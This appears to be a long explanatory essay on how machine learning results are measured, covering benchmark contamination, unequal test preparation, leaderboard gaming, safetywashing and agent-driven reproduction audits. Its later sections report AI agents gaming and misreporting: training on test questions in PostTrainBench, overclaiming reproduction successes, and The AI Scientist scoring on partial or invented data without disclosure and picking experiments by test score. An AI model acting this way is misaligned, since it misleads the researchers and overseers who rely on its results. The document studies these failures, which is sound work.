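N is the number of adjustable values in the network, and D is the number of words or pieces of words in its training text. At equal training compute C, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by an average of 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Around then, developers had begun to mention exam-style training material in their reports.

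The researchers then gave all the models the same preparation:

1. They trained every model on about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests before MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before GSM8K.
2. They ran the benchmarks again. Many older models improved enormously, some from the level of guessing, while newer models gained little. The difference between old and new was now small and not statistically significant.
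3. As a check, they gave the extra training only to copies of the older models. The copies beat the originals by slightly more than the newer models had.
4. They trained both groups on the same material once more, and the lead disappeared.

Another experiment made memorised questions an unlikely explanation. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, normally score a model by which answer it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models did no better than older ones under this method, but they scored much higher than the older ones when the researchers listed the same answers as multiple-choice options. When the researchers removed the multiple-choice format from MMLU, the newer models' advantage disappeared. The questions had not changed, so the newer models had apparently become better at multiple-choice exams without gaining knowledge.

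Equal preparation also changed the language models' rankings, whereas the rankings of image classifiers had barely changed when Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test. On GSM8K, models moved by 7.7 places on average and by as many as 21. On MMLU, they moved by 4.8 places on average and by as many as 16.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the situation to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban such training, and other athletes took it up. The original ranking is still useful to someone who wants to use a model as it comes, because the developer's preparation comes with the model. But a researcher who wants to know whether a new design is better needs to compare the models after equal preparation.

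### Equal preparation on 24 benchmarks

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, prepared 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks. They wanted to know whether different benchmarks would then rank the models alike, and measured this with Kendall's τ:

τ = share of model pairs in the same order − share in the opposite order

The average τ between two benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks ordered about 76% of model pairs the same way before the preparation and 88% after it. Equal preparation therefore restored some of the stability that Hardt had found in ImageNet rankings. But the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion adjustable values, so many pairs were easy to order, and the average is weaker evidence that benchmarks agree on two models of similar quality. The researchers had also excluded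 six benchmarks because of problems such as models failing to improve with training.

The choice of practice material can also greatly affect a model's score. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets in turn, and its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by over 16% depending on the dataset. They proposed training each model on the benchmark's own questions without the answers. After one solved example, the model produces many attempts at each question, and training rewards the attempts that match its most common answer.

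They tried this on models that other groups had fine-tuned for mathematics. In the original papers, these models had beaten their shared base model by 27 points on average. Once every model had been given the practice training, the lead almost vanished, though a model trained on a stronger model's solutions stayed ahead. The original papers each used their own test conditions, so part of the 27-point lead may never have been real. The practice was also reinforcement learning, much like the training some of the fine-tuned models had already received. The base model could evidently catch up with little extra training, but this does not mean the fine-tuning had achieved nothing.

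Equal preparation could also change developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a paper from ICML 2026, treats the competition as a mathematical game. With current benchmarks, the game has no Nash equilibrium, which means that at least one developer can always do better by changing only its own strategy. If the organisers tune every model before the test, then under mild conditions the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which models are ranked by their underlying quality. Organisers can only tune models whose developers let outsiders train them.

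### New problems for an old test

Contamination gives a model a more direct advantage than practice does, because the model has seen the actual test questions. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) looked for contamination by writing GSM1k, a new version of GSM8K.

People wrote the new problems without help from a language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to write one that took a similar number of steps. Other people then solved it without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the answers differed. From the remaining problems, the researchers selected 1,205 whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

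The rebuilt ImageNet test had turned out harder than the original, so the researchers checked whether the new problems were harder than the old ones. When people were shown one new problem and four old ones, they picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two language models older than GSM8K, which could not have been trained on it, did about equally well on both versions.

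Some newer models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, and most members of the Phi and Mistral families showed a drop. For a model that solves about 80% of the problems, the difference between its scores on the two tests has a standard error of about 1.6 points, because each test is only a sample of possible problems. The largest drops were much too big to be due to chance, but a drop of two points could be. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8K problems also tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had memorised some of those problems.

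The leading models of the time showed almost no drop. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, but the researchers doubted this. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and it seemed unlikely that Mistral had kept the test out of that model's data alone. A strong model can probably solve school problems whether or not they were in its training data, so contamination matters most when a test is still hard for the models.

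### Contamination in 2026

By 2026, many people judged leading models by SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI assembled in 2024. In each task, the model has to fix a real bug in an open-source program, and hidden tests check the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

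The first was contamination, since the original fixes were on the internet. OpenAI had one model prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to try to extract what they had memorized about each task. All three could reproduce some of the fixes or the exact wording of some tasks. This proves that the models had seen part of the benchmark, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores.

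Some of the hidden tests were also faulty. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that one of its models could not solve reliably and found serious flaws in 59% of them. One test required a function name that wasn't in the task description. A programmer who solved the problem but chose another name would fail that test, while a model that remembered the original fix could pass.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23% to 80% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests that were lenient enough to accept incomplete fixes. In other cases the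 model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement.

The most direct evidence of contamination comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), which tested four Chinese base models (models that have had only their first, general training). Each model received a few solved examples and a test question, and could keep writing after it had answered. Some went on to write out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the answer, and the question had not been in the input. The paper then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks with every leaked question marked wrong.

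| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), leaked | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| GSM8K (mathematics), leaked | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| OpenBookQA (science), leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| Average score | 78.0 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| Average with leaked questions marked wrong | 76.5 | 78.6 | 75.0 | 68.6 |

After the correction, Baidu's ERNIE fell from first place to last. But the correction counts every leaked question as one ERNIE could not have solved on its own, which is too harsh. On GSM8K, ERNIE earned 17.2 points from the 19.9% of problems that had not leaked, so it solved about 86% of those, compared with 92% of the leaked ones. It may have memorised some of the other problems without reciting them exactly, so 86% could be too high an estimate of what it can solve without memorisation. The experiment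 proves that the test questions were in the training data, but it does not show where ERNIE would rank if it had not been trained on them.

The same researchers found similar signs in a finished model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. One task asked for a harmony in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, its list included the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test would check, although the task did not mention them. As the model solved 63 tasks, its output included a hidden rule on 9 of them, compared with 1 for its predecessor.

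In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) compared the scores of 47 public models on original and reworded questions from four benchmarks. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Their method could detect contamination. On GSM8K, a model that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions fell 17 places when the questions were reworded. Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination had raised most models' scores by similar amounts.

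These models date from around the time of Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5, and the leaks of November 2026 affected models far less evenly. A move of three places matters when a paper claims first place. Rewording a question removes the benefit of having memorised it, but not of having practised on the same kind of question. This is probably why Xiao and Cheng found the ranking almost unchanged, while giving models equal preparation had moved them by several places.

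### The museum of everything

Even if a benchmark had no contamination and every model had the same preparation, its score would measure only some tasks, though its name might suggest more. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares general benchmarks to a museum in a children's book that supposedly holds everything in the world. Grover, from *Sesame Street*, walks through its rooms and comes to a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

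"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" discusses ImageNet and GLUE, which researchers treated as tests of vision and language understanding in general. It argues that a benchmark contains a limited number of examples, which particular people chose at a particular time. To generalise from a sample, one has to know what it is a sample of, and nobody can list all the tasks that general ability would include. A score can therefore support a claim about a specified kind of task but not about ability in general, even if more tasks are added to the benchmark.

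Benchmarks agree strongly when models have had equal preparation for them. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt found that a single underlying factor then explained 86% of the variation in scores, so the models do seem to differ in something broader than skill at one test. But the 24 benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice language tests, and a factor they share may not predict how a model does at very different tasks. A benchmark can therefore be a useful guide to similar tests without supporting a claim about general ability.

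Benchmarks often have trouble supporting even weaker claims than that. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many were presented as tests of something broad, such as reasoning or harmlessness, that has no agreed definition. Only 16% of the 445 used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. In the MMLU experiment, for example, results on a test of knowledge turned out to depend heavily on skill with multiple-choice questions.

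The European Union's AI Act also gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks, as Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues point out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*. A company could face extra duties, or avoid them, because of a score whose meaning researchers dispute.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, avoids fixed questions altogether. A visitor types any request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model using the Bradley-Terry formula:

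P(A beats B) = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)

where a and b are the scores of models A and B. Nobody can memorise the questions in advance, and the votes come from people with real requests.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, accused Chatbot Arena of favouring a few large companies. These companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest score would, on average, be about two standard errors too high. The researchers also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, which they could use to tune their models to its visitors' preferences. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models competed on the same leaderboard.

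The operators replied that the paper contained factual errors and that any developer was welcome to submit more versions. They said the ranking was not unfair just because one company chose to test more than another. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) notes that the extent of the problem is still disputed.

Luck is probably the smaller part of the advantage a company gets from trying 27 versions of a model, because new votes after release can correct a lucky score. The company also learns which style visitors prefer, and that benefit lasts. Trying many versions is a form of the unequal tuning found in earlier papers.

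The site had tightened its rules in April 2025, a few weeks before the paper appeared. Meta had reached second place with an experimental version of Llama 4 that it had adjusted to please voters and that differed from the version it released. The operators said that Meta had not followed their policy as they intended, and they changed the policy to make this less likely. Other weaknesses do not depend on how well the operators behave. Fleisig and colleagues used more than 100,000 public votes to show that dishonest voting could raise a model by up to 15 or 20 places, as could a biased selection of requests or competing models.

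### Safety scores that rise with capability

AI safety benchmarks have a further problem with construct validity, because a model can score better on them just by being more capable. To measure this in *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined many models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, then calculated how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlated with those capability scores.

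Scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed models' general capability, including scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Scores on others did not, and more capable models were generally less safe on a test of dangerous knowledge in fields such as biology. Eriksson and colleagues count this among the newer reasons to question what benchmarks measure.

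Suppose that, across many models, each extra point of general capability goes with one extra point on a safety test. A company's new model scores 10 points higher than its old one on both. The company can truthfully report its best safety score so far, but a larger network would probably have gained the same 10 points without any new work on safety. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such a gain as progress in safety research.

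A more capable model may really repeat fewer falsehoods, and its users benefit whatever caused the improvement. But the correlation between safety scores and general capability weakens the claim that a particular safety method produced the gain. An ablation could support that claim if it showed that the method raised the safety score and left general capability about the same.

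## From 2018: re-running published experiments

Ablation results, like every other result in a paper, come from experiments that the authors ran themselves. Reviewers seldom have time to repeat these experiments, and for years other researchers had little reason to. In 2018 Joelle Pineau, a computer scientist at McGill University, started the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge to encourage researchers to do so. Participants picked a published paper, tried to reproduce its results and reported what happened.

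The challenge worked well for teaching, and the University of Amsterdam built a course around it. Established researchers had less to gain from it. *MLRC 2026*, NeurIPS's short history of the challenge, explains that the field rewards novelty, and a reproduction offers no new design, dataset or record result.

In 2019 NeurIPS added a checklist to its submission form (Pineau et al., 2021). Authors had to state, for example, which hyperparameters they had tried and how many times they had run each experiment. Reviewers who could not run the code had to trust their answers.

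By 2019, Edward Raff had tried to rebuild the methods of 255 papers from their descriptions, without using the authors' code. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) report in *RECLAIM* that he reproduced 162 of them, or 64%. This is a stricter test than running the authors' code, which would repeat any bug along with the result. But failures are harder to interpret, because each of the 93 could have come from a false result, a detail the paper left out, or a mistake by Raff.

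### An audit of the best papers at ICML

An AI agent is a language model that can write a program, run it, read the error messages and try again. By 2026, agents could do much of the work that had made reproductions slow, and several groups used them to check hundreds of papers.

SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, tried to reproduce the results of all 168 papers that ICML had chosen for talks in 2026, the top 0.7% of the main track's submissions. SAI's system downloaded the code, models and data, ran the experiments and compared the results with each paper's claims, one by one. According to *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, the system reproduced more than 40% of the claims for 34 papers, and more than 80% for only 8.

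The total number of papers that those 34 and 8 came from is less clear. The article from 机器之心 gives 105, the number of papers for which SAI completed its runs. 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, gives 92, the number with at least five claims that could be checked. The 8 papers are either 8% or 9% of the total, and the 34 are either 32% or 37%, a difference that hardly matters. 程's statement that 58 of the 92 papers could no longer be reproduced is more misleading, because those 58 are the papers that did not pass the 40% mark, and some of their claims may have held up.

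SAI reproduced between 28% and 30% of the median paper's claims. This figure counts as failures the experiments that never started, stopped early or needed more hardware than SAI had. Without those experiments, the median was between 42% and 50%. Unfinished experiments therefore explain a good part of the shortfall, but not all of it.

Some of the faults were plainly the authors'. One paper's main selling point was that it trained only 0.77% of a model's adjustable values, but the released model had 6.31% of them trained, about eight times as many. Another paper had a table of reliability scores from a "judge" model, but the released code included neither the judge nor a program to calculate the scores. Four papers depended on models that companies had since taken offline, so nobody can repeat those experiments exactly, even if they were sound.

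Agents save programming time, but the computing still costs money. By SAI's estimate, re-running all of a paper's experiments would cost a median of $8,900. For 17 of the 105 papers it would cost over $100,000, and for one of them nearly $2.2 million.

### 2,226 papers in 19 days

In the same month, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, invited anyone with an agent to join in. The event ran from 15 July to 2 August (Hugging Face, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, 2026). Early entrants could get $20 of computing time, and the participants with the best reproductions shared $4,000 worth. Each participant published a logbook with the experiments and results for each claim, and a language model then judged it.

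Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers, about a third of those ICML had accepted.

| Outcome | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | about 1,135 | 51% |
| All claims reproduced | 266 | 12% |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | about 510 | 23% |
| Teams reached conflicting results | 242 | 11% |

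A paper could easily qualify for the first row, because the organisers had extracted an average of 16 claims per paper. It could also fall into several rows, with one claim verified and another contested. The shares may not hold for the rest of the conference, because participants chose their own papers and probably preferred those they could check with few resources.

The 242 conflicts are a reason to be cautious about the method, because when two teams disagree about the same claim, either one of them is wrong or they tested different things. The organisers rechecked every claimed falsification and found that some were mistaken.

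Some of the reported problems were real. One paper's theorem about robustness had a flaw. Another paper's experiments stopped before the point where a counterexample appeared. A third paper's code used a different training formula from the one in the text. The organisers wrote to authors about such findings, and by August several authors had confirmed them and begun corrections.

### Ten arithmetic problems in place of the method

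The event had its own leaderboard, which gave participants a reason to produce many low-effort logbooks. Jude Ighomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, tried to reproduce a paper about language models that read long texts in segments. One of the paper's claims was that its method needs about a sixth of the usual memory for very long inputs.

Ighomena did not run the method. In the test recorded in the logbook, Claude Haiku 4.5, an unrelated model from Anthropic, tried ten mathematics problems twice each. It solved three on the first attempt and no more on the second. Ighomena judged four of the paper's six claims "inconclusive". For the other two, including the one about memory, Ighomena recorded results "directionally consistent with the paper's claim at toy scale", although nothing in the test measured memory. Ighomena estimated that each of these results was worth one point,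 compared with two for a verified claim.

Hugging Face had told agents to use a toy test only when the real one was unavailable or infeasible, to say what had prevented it, and never to present the toy test as a full reproduction. The rule makes sense when the toy test is a genuine small version of the experiment. If a method is supposed to help networks with billions of adjustable values, trying it on a small network gives some evidence about it, even though the benefit might appear only at full size. Testing another company's model on ten mathematics problems gives no evidence about the method.

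A verdict of "falsified" can be just as hard to interpret. *Falsification logbook* rejects all six claims of a paper on how language models cope as problems require them to relate more things at once. Its author ran no model and only recalculated percentages from the paper's own tables and figures. The paper reported that accuracy on one task fell by 39.7%. The logbook calculated a fall of 39.7 percentage points, or 60%, so the paper had understated its finding. Elsewhere the paper reported a drop of 45% where its data gave 35%. The last objection, which is more serious if correct, is that some averages the paper gave for one group of problems covered all the problems, and that the order of the results within the group was reversed.

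### Comparing the paper with its code

Reading a program takes far fewer resources than running it. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues built AuditOwl, a system that reads papers' code, and tried it on 100 papers with experiments, drawn at random from the main track of NeurIPS 2025 (*Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*). The random draw makes their figures a better guide to ordinary papers than those from SAI's audit of the top 0.7% or from the papers that the July participants picked themselves.

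For each paper, an agent searched the released code for the evidence behind the claims and noted where the code and the claims disagreed. Each finding then went through a second pass meant to refute it. About half of the findings that survived came with a small program that a person could run to confirm them.

AuditOwl could retrieve code for 87 of the 100 papers. It reported 609 discrepancies in those papers, a median of 7 per paper, and rated 388 as medium or high severity. It found code that produced every traced result for only 8% of papers. The most common faults were incomplete code and code that differed from the paper's description.

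Eleven machine learning researchers checked 120 of the findings and judged 1.7% of them incorrect, or 10% if trivial ones count. AuditOwl is therefore seldom wrong when it reports a discrepancy, but the check did not measure how many discrepancies it missed. A missing script also does not make a number false, since the authors may have calculated it correctly and never tidied up the program.

Agents can also look for errors by reading only a paper's text. A checker based on OpenAI's GPT-5 flagged at least one objective error in 99.2% of the papers it read, with an average of 4.7 per paper. More than half of the errors were in mathematics and formulas. About a sixth of what it flagged was not an error, and it missed around 40% of the real ones. A more useful figure is the 31% of the NeurIPS papers that had an error that might change how a reader interprets the results.

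### How often the agent is at fault

When an agent fails to reproduce a result, the paper may be wrong or the agent may be incompetent. Salunkhe and colleagues measured how often agents succeed, using 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025:

1. For each paper they chose the cheapest experiment that still supported the main claim, and fixed in advance the score that an agent had to reach. One paper, for example, proposed a new way of adapting an image model, and the target was its accuracy of 79.42% on a benchmark of satellite photographs.
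2. The agent received the paper, whatever its authors had released, and a budget of time on graphics processors.
3. It installed the software, ran the experiment and wrote a report.
4. Another language model ignored the report's conclusions and traced each number to the run that had produced it. Copying the score from the paper earned nothing.

The best of four agents reproduced 14 of 34 results when the authors had released their code, data and trained model. The best result fell to 9 of 33 when the agents had to train the model themselves, and to 5 of 33 when they had no code and had to implement the method from the paper's description.

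The first of these figures is the most surprising, because Salunkhe and colleagues had checked by hand that everything the agent needed was there. These are the outcomes of all 400 attempts, four for each paper:

| What happened | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Reproduced the result | 72 |
| Ran the right experiment but missed the target | 76 |
| Rewrote the method without checking it against the paper | 63 |
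| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| Measured the wrong released model or file | 38 |
| Broke down before producing a number | 31 |
| Could not install the software | 24 |
| Never started an experiment | 13 |
| Copied a number that came with the code | 9 |
| Not classified | 28 |

Only the second row gives much reason to doubt the papers, and even there the cause might be the random seed, different hardware or a mistake by the agent. Salunkhe and colleagues could not tell which, because nobody had repeated the experiments by hand on the same computers. Nearly all the rows below the second describe mistakes by the agents, though the papers' authors were partly responsible for a few. For seven papers, the released model had different settings from those in the paper.

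Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their computing budget, so most agents gave up or thought they had finished before running out of resources. The agents also misjudged their own work, claiming 128 successes where the grader confirmed 73 (one of them appears in another row of the table, because a separate model sorted the outcomes). MiniMax-M2.7, the weakest of the four, claimed 43 successes and had 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest, claimed 19 and had 27. These errors support the decision by the organisers of the July event to tell their judge not to trust the verdict in a logbook.

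Rates like these determine what a failed reproduction is worth. Suppose that an agent reproduces 41% of true results and, through some error, 5% of false ones, and that a reader is 80% sure of a result beforehand. A successful reproduction raises this to 97%:

0.8 × 0.41 ÷ (0.8 × 0.41 + 0.2 × 0.05) = 0.97

If the agent fails to reproduce a result, the reader's confidence in that result falls only to 71%, because the agent also fails on most true results. If the agent reproduced just 15% of true results, a failure would leave the reader 78% sure, almost as sure as before.

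A failed reproduction is stronger evidence against a paper when the agent is better. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money, so their figures probably understate what was possible in 2026. They mention that recent models can do nearly all the tasks in CORE-Bench, an older benchmark that involves rerunning released code, but it includes only papers whose code is known to work. Nobody has published a comparable success rate for SAI's system, so it is impossible to say how much of its median of 28% to 30% was due to the papers.

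### A reproduced score against a weak rival

If an agent gets 79.42% on the satellite photographs, it confirms the numerical claim, which is the first step on Qiu's ladder. Readers presumably care more about whether the new method is better than the older ones, but the agent did not tune the older methods and was not required to run them.

Most of the neural recommender systems that Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues got running from the original code often lost to well-tuned simple methods. An audit that checked only whether the code ran would have rated these systems well.

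In the first invented example about the value of a win, 420 of the 690 winners were no better than the methods they replaced. A rerun with the same code, settings and random seed could reproduce all 420 of those wins, because it would repeat the unequal tuning or lucky run behind each one. The share of winners that were really better would stay at 39%. A new seed would expose some of the lucky runs, but a rerun tests the comparison only if it tunes the rival methods too. Agents can also help with this, since a language model can now build a strong baseline in half an hour.

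An exact reproduction is still useful because it catches bugs, missing steps and invented numbers. The paper whose experiment trained 6.31% of a model instead of 0.77% would have misled even a reader who understood baselines well.

### Where a correction can go

A researcher who finds such an error has few places to publish it. 机器之心 reports that a flawed paper can still win its authors citations and jobs, and that conferences rarely reopen the case when someone finds that the results don't match. An OpenAI researcher prompted the article by complaining that the big conferences accept too much exaggeration and fakery, and that people at the leading companies hardly read the papers any more. According to the article, those companies still use conference papers to choose whom to hire.

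*Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) proposes that conferences review and publish such findings themselves. It argues that a flawed paper does the most damage when it has won a prize, because it encourages others to exaggerate, draws money away from careful work, and leads later researchers to waste months building on a false result. One of its examples is a 2022 ICML Outstanding Paper, which claimed that condensing a dataset into a few artificial examples helps to protect privacy. Other researchers publicly disputed it.

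Such a track would have its own problems. Refuting a paper is also a kind of win, like beating a system, and an author who needs a refutation to publish may choose the reading of a claim that is easiest to refute. Some participants in July wrongly reported claims as falsified, even though only computing credits were at stake. Reviewers would have no more time to check the critique than they had for the original. And if a conference published only failed reproductions, its record of reproductions would become as one-sided as its record of wins.

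The track that NeurIPS opened in 2026 avoids the last problem by accepting confirmations and partial successes as well as failures. It makes the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge part of the conference, which NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes as an experiment. Authors must first have their study accepted by *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, the journal that judges papers by their evidence rather than by whether they set records. A committee then decides only whether the study suits the track.

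The first 16 papers are due to appear in Sydney on 10 December. According to the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026), AuditOwl won best paper, and one of the two other awards went to a critique of min-p sampling, a rule for choosing a language model's next word. Two of the original papers were each the subject of two separate studies, so the 16 papers cover fewer than 16 originals.

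## From 2024: AI agents that produce such papers

The agents that re-ran ICML papers in 2026 can also write their own papers. One of the first systems to do this, The AI Scientist, came out in 2024. It proposes an idea in machine learning, writes the code, runs the experiments, drafts a paper and reviews the draft. In February 2026 another system, FARS, finished 100 papers in 228 hours without human help, at an average cost of $1,040 each, according to *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026). SAI estimates that re-running the experiments of one of ICML's selected papers typically costs more than eight times as much.

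Papers that only claim to beat other systems are the easiest to automate, because a program can calculate a benchmark score in minutes and nobody has to judge whether the idea is interesting. An agent can make a change, read the new score, keep the change if the score went up, and repeat.

### One loop, step by step

Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, tested how well agents run such a loop. Each agent got a small base model, one benchmark and ten hours on a graphics processor, and had to train the model to score as high as possible without using the test questions as training data. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Google's Gemma 3 4B for HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems:

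1. The agent tried the base model on 20 problems. It solved none.
2. The agent found programming exercises on the web and wrote a training program. It added a filter to remove any exercise that contained one of more than 70 function names from HumanEval.
3. It began training on about 203,000 examples, but the run hit a time limit after almost six hours, with nine hours of work still to go.
4. It cut the training set to 20,000 examples and trained again. This model solved 28.7% of 150 problems.
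5. With 48 minutes left, it trained on 30,000 examples, going through them twice instead of once. The score rose to 37.3%, and the agent submitted this model.

The last model was probably better than the one before, but the agent had changed both the number of examples and the number of passes, so it could not tell which change had helped. An ablation would have taken time without raising the score. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the agent had checked its progress on most of the problems that decided its final result. This does little harm when an agent chooses between two models, but it can do much more harm in a loop with hundreds of rounds.

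The models trained by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2% over seven benchmarks and four base models. The untrained models averaged 7.5%, and the versions their developers had trained as assistants averaged 51.1%. But including a few solved examples in the input raised the untrained models' average to 18.1%. This increase is two thirds of the agent's gain and required no training, so much of that gain may have come from learning how to present an answer.

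Agents sometimes beat the developers on a narrow target. One trained Gemma to score 89% on a test of calling software functions, while Google's own version, trained for many other uses as well, scored 67%. Scores have since risen. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 36.5% with one of the base models, compared with 44.8% for the developer's version. Papers now report competing scores on PostTrainBench, and *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that raised them.

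Some agents broke the rules by training on the test questions or submitting a model that its developer had already finished. *ImportAI 449* adds that some wrote test questions directly into their training programs. Rank and colleagues used a language model to look for such cases and gave each one it caught the base model's score.

### Keeping whatever raises the score

An agent loop can also select lucky results without breaking any rules. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent adjust the training of a small language model. According to *Autoresearch* (2026), a summary of a newsletter report, the agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut training time by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

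If 2% of useless changes looked like improvements by chance, a loop that tried 700 useless changes would keep 14. The shorter total time suggests that some of Karpathy's changes worked, and he called all of them "real". But *An apple picking model for AI R&D* notes that his changes included changes of random seed, which cannot make a method better. Someone would have to test each change again with new seeds to find the useful ones.

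A large, real gain may also fail to carry over to other models. Tokenfeed's *Claude crushed an alignment benchmark then flopped in the real world* describes an Anthropic experiment in using a weak model to train a stronger one. The score ran from 0, for no improvement, to 1, for the stronger model's full potential. People reached 0.23 in seven days, and a group of Claude agents reached 0.97 in five more days. The experiments used small models, and the gain disappeared when Anthropic applied the best method to a model it sells.

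People select again when they decide which automated papers to publicise. The developers of The AI Scientist's second version disclosed that they had submitted three papers to a 2025 workshop and that one had scored high enough for acceptance. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer could instead submit many cheap papers and mention only the successes. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, sees the same bias in reports of AI's contributions to research.

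### Four faults on an invented task

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two automated systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist, for faults that would inflate their results. They invented a task so that it could not have been in any model's training data. A program must learn a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles", for accepting or rejecting rows of coloured shapes.

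**Easy benchmarks.** Each system had to choose four of 20 datasets, which had meaningless names and came in five levels of difficulty. When The AI Scientist could see the record score for each dataset, 47% of its choices were from the easiest level, compared with 18% when it could not. Agent Laboratory picked the first four datasets on the list 82% of the time, regardless of difficulty. Both systems chose before running their own methods, so they could not have been selecting datasets on which those methods had won.

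Luo and colleagues checked The AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory for data leakage by reversing 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that a properly tested program should score no more than about 80% or 70%. They found no sign that either system had used the test answers in training. But The AI Scientist scored above this limit in 5 of 20 runs, and reached 100% in three of them. It had often tested on part of the data or on examples it had made up, and its papers did not always mention this. Agent Laboratory did something similar in 2 of 20 runs.

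To test whether the systems misused metrics, the researchers offered them two equally reasonable measures of accuracy and arranged the errors so that one gave a better score. Neither system consistently chose the one with the better score. When the instructions listed the shape-based measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, whether its score was better or worse. The AI Scientist replaced both measures with others in 16 of 40 runs.

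**Selection after the fact.** Both systems run several experiments and choose one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues gave them sets of five finished experiments, ranked by their scores on the training and tuning examples. In the normal sets, the test scores followed the same order. In the altered sets, the researchers reversed the test scores, so the experiment that had done best in training did worst on the test. These are the shares of 200 trials in which each system chose each experiment:

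| Rank in training and tuning | Agent Laboratory, normal | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist, normal | AI Scientist, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist never chose the worst experiment until that experiment had the highest test score, and then chose it about half the time. The reversed scores were unnatural. A careful researcher might suspect a bug in an experiment that did well in tuning and badly on the test, but that would be a reason to investigate, not to report the experiment with the best test score.

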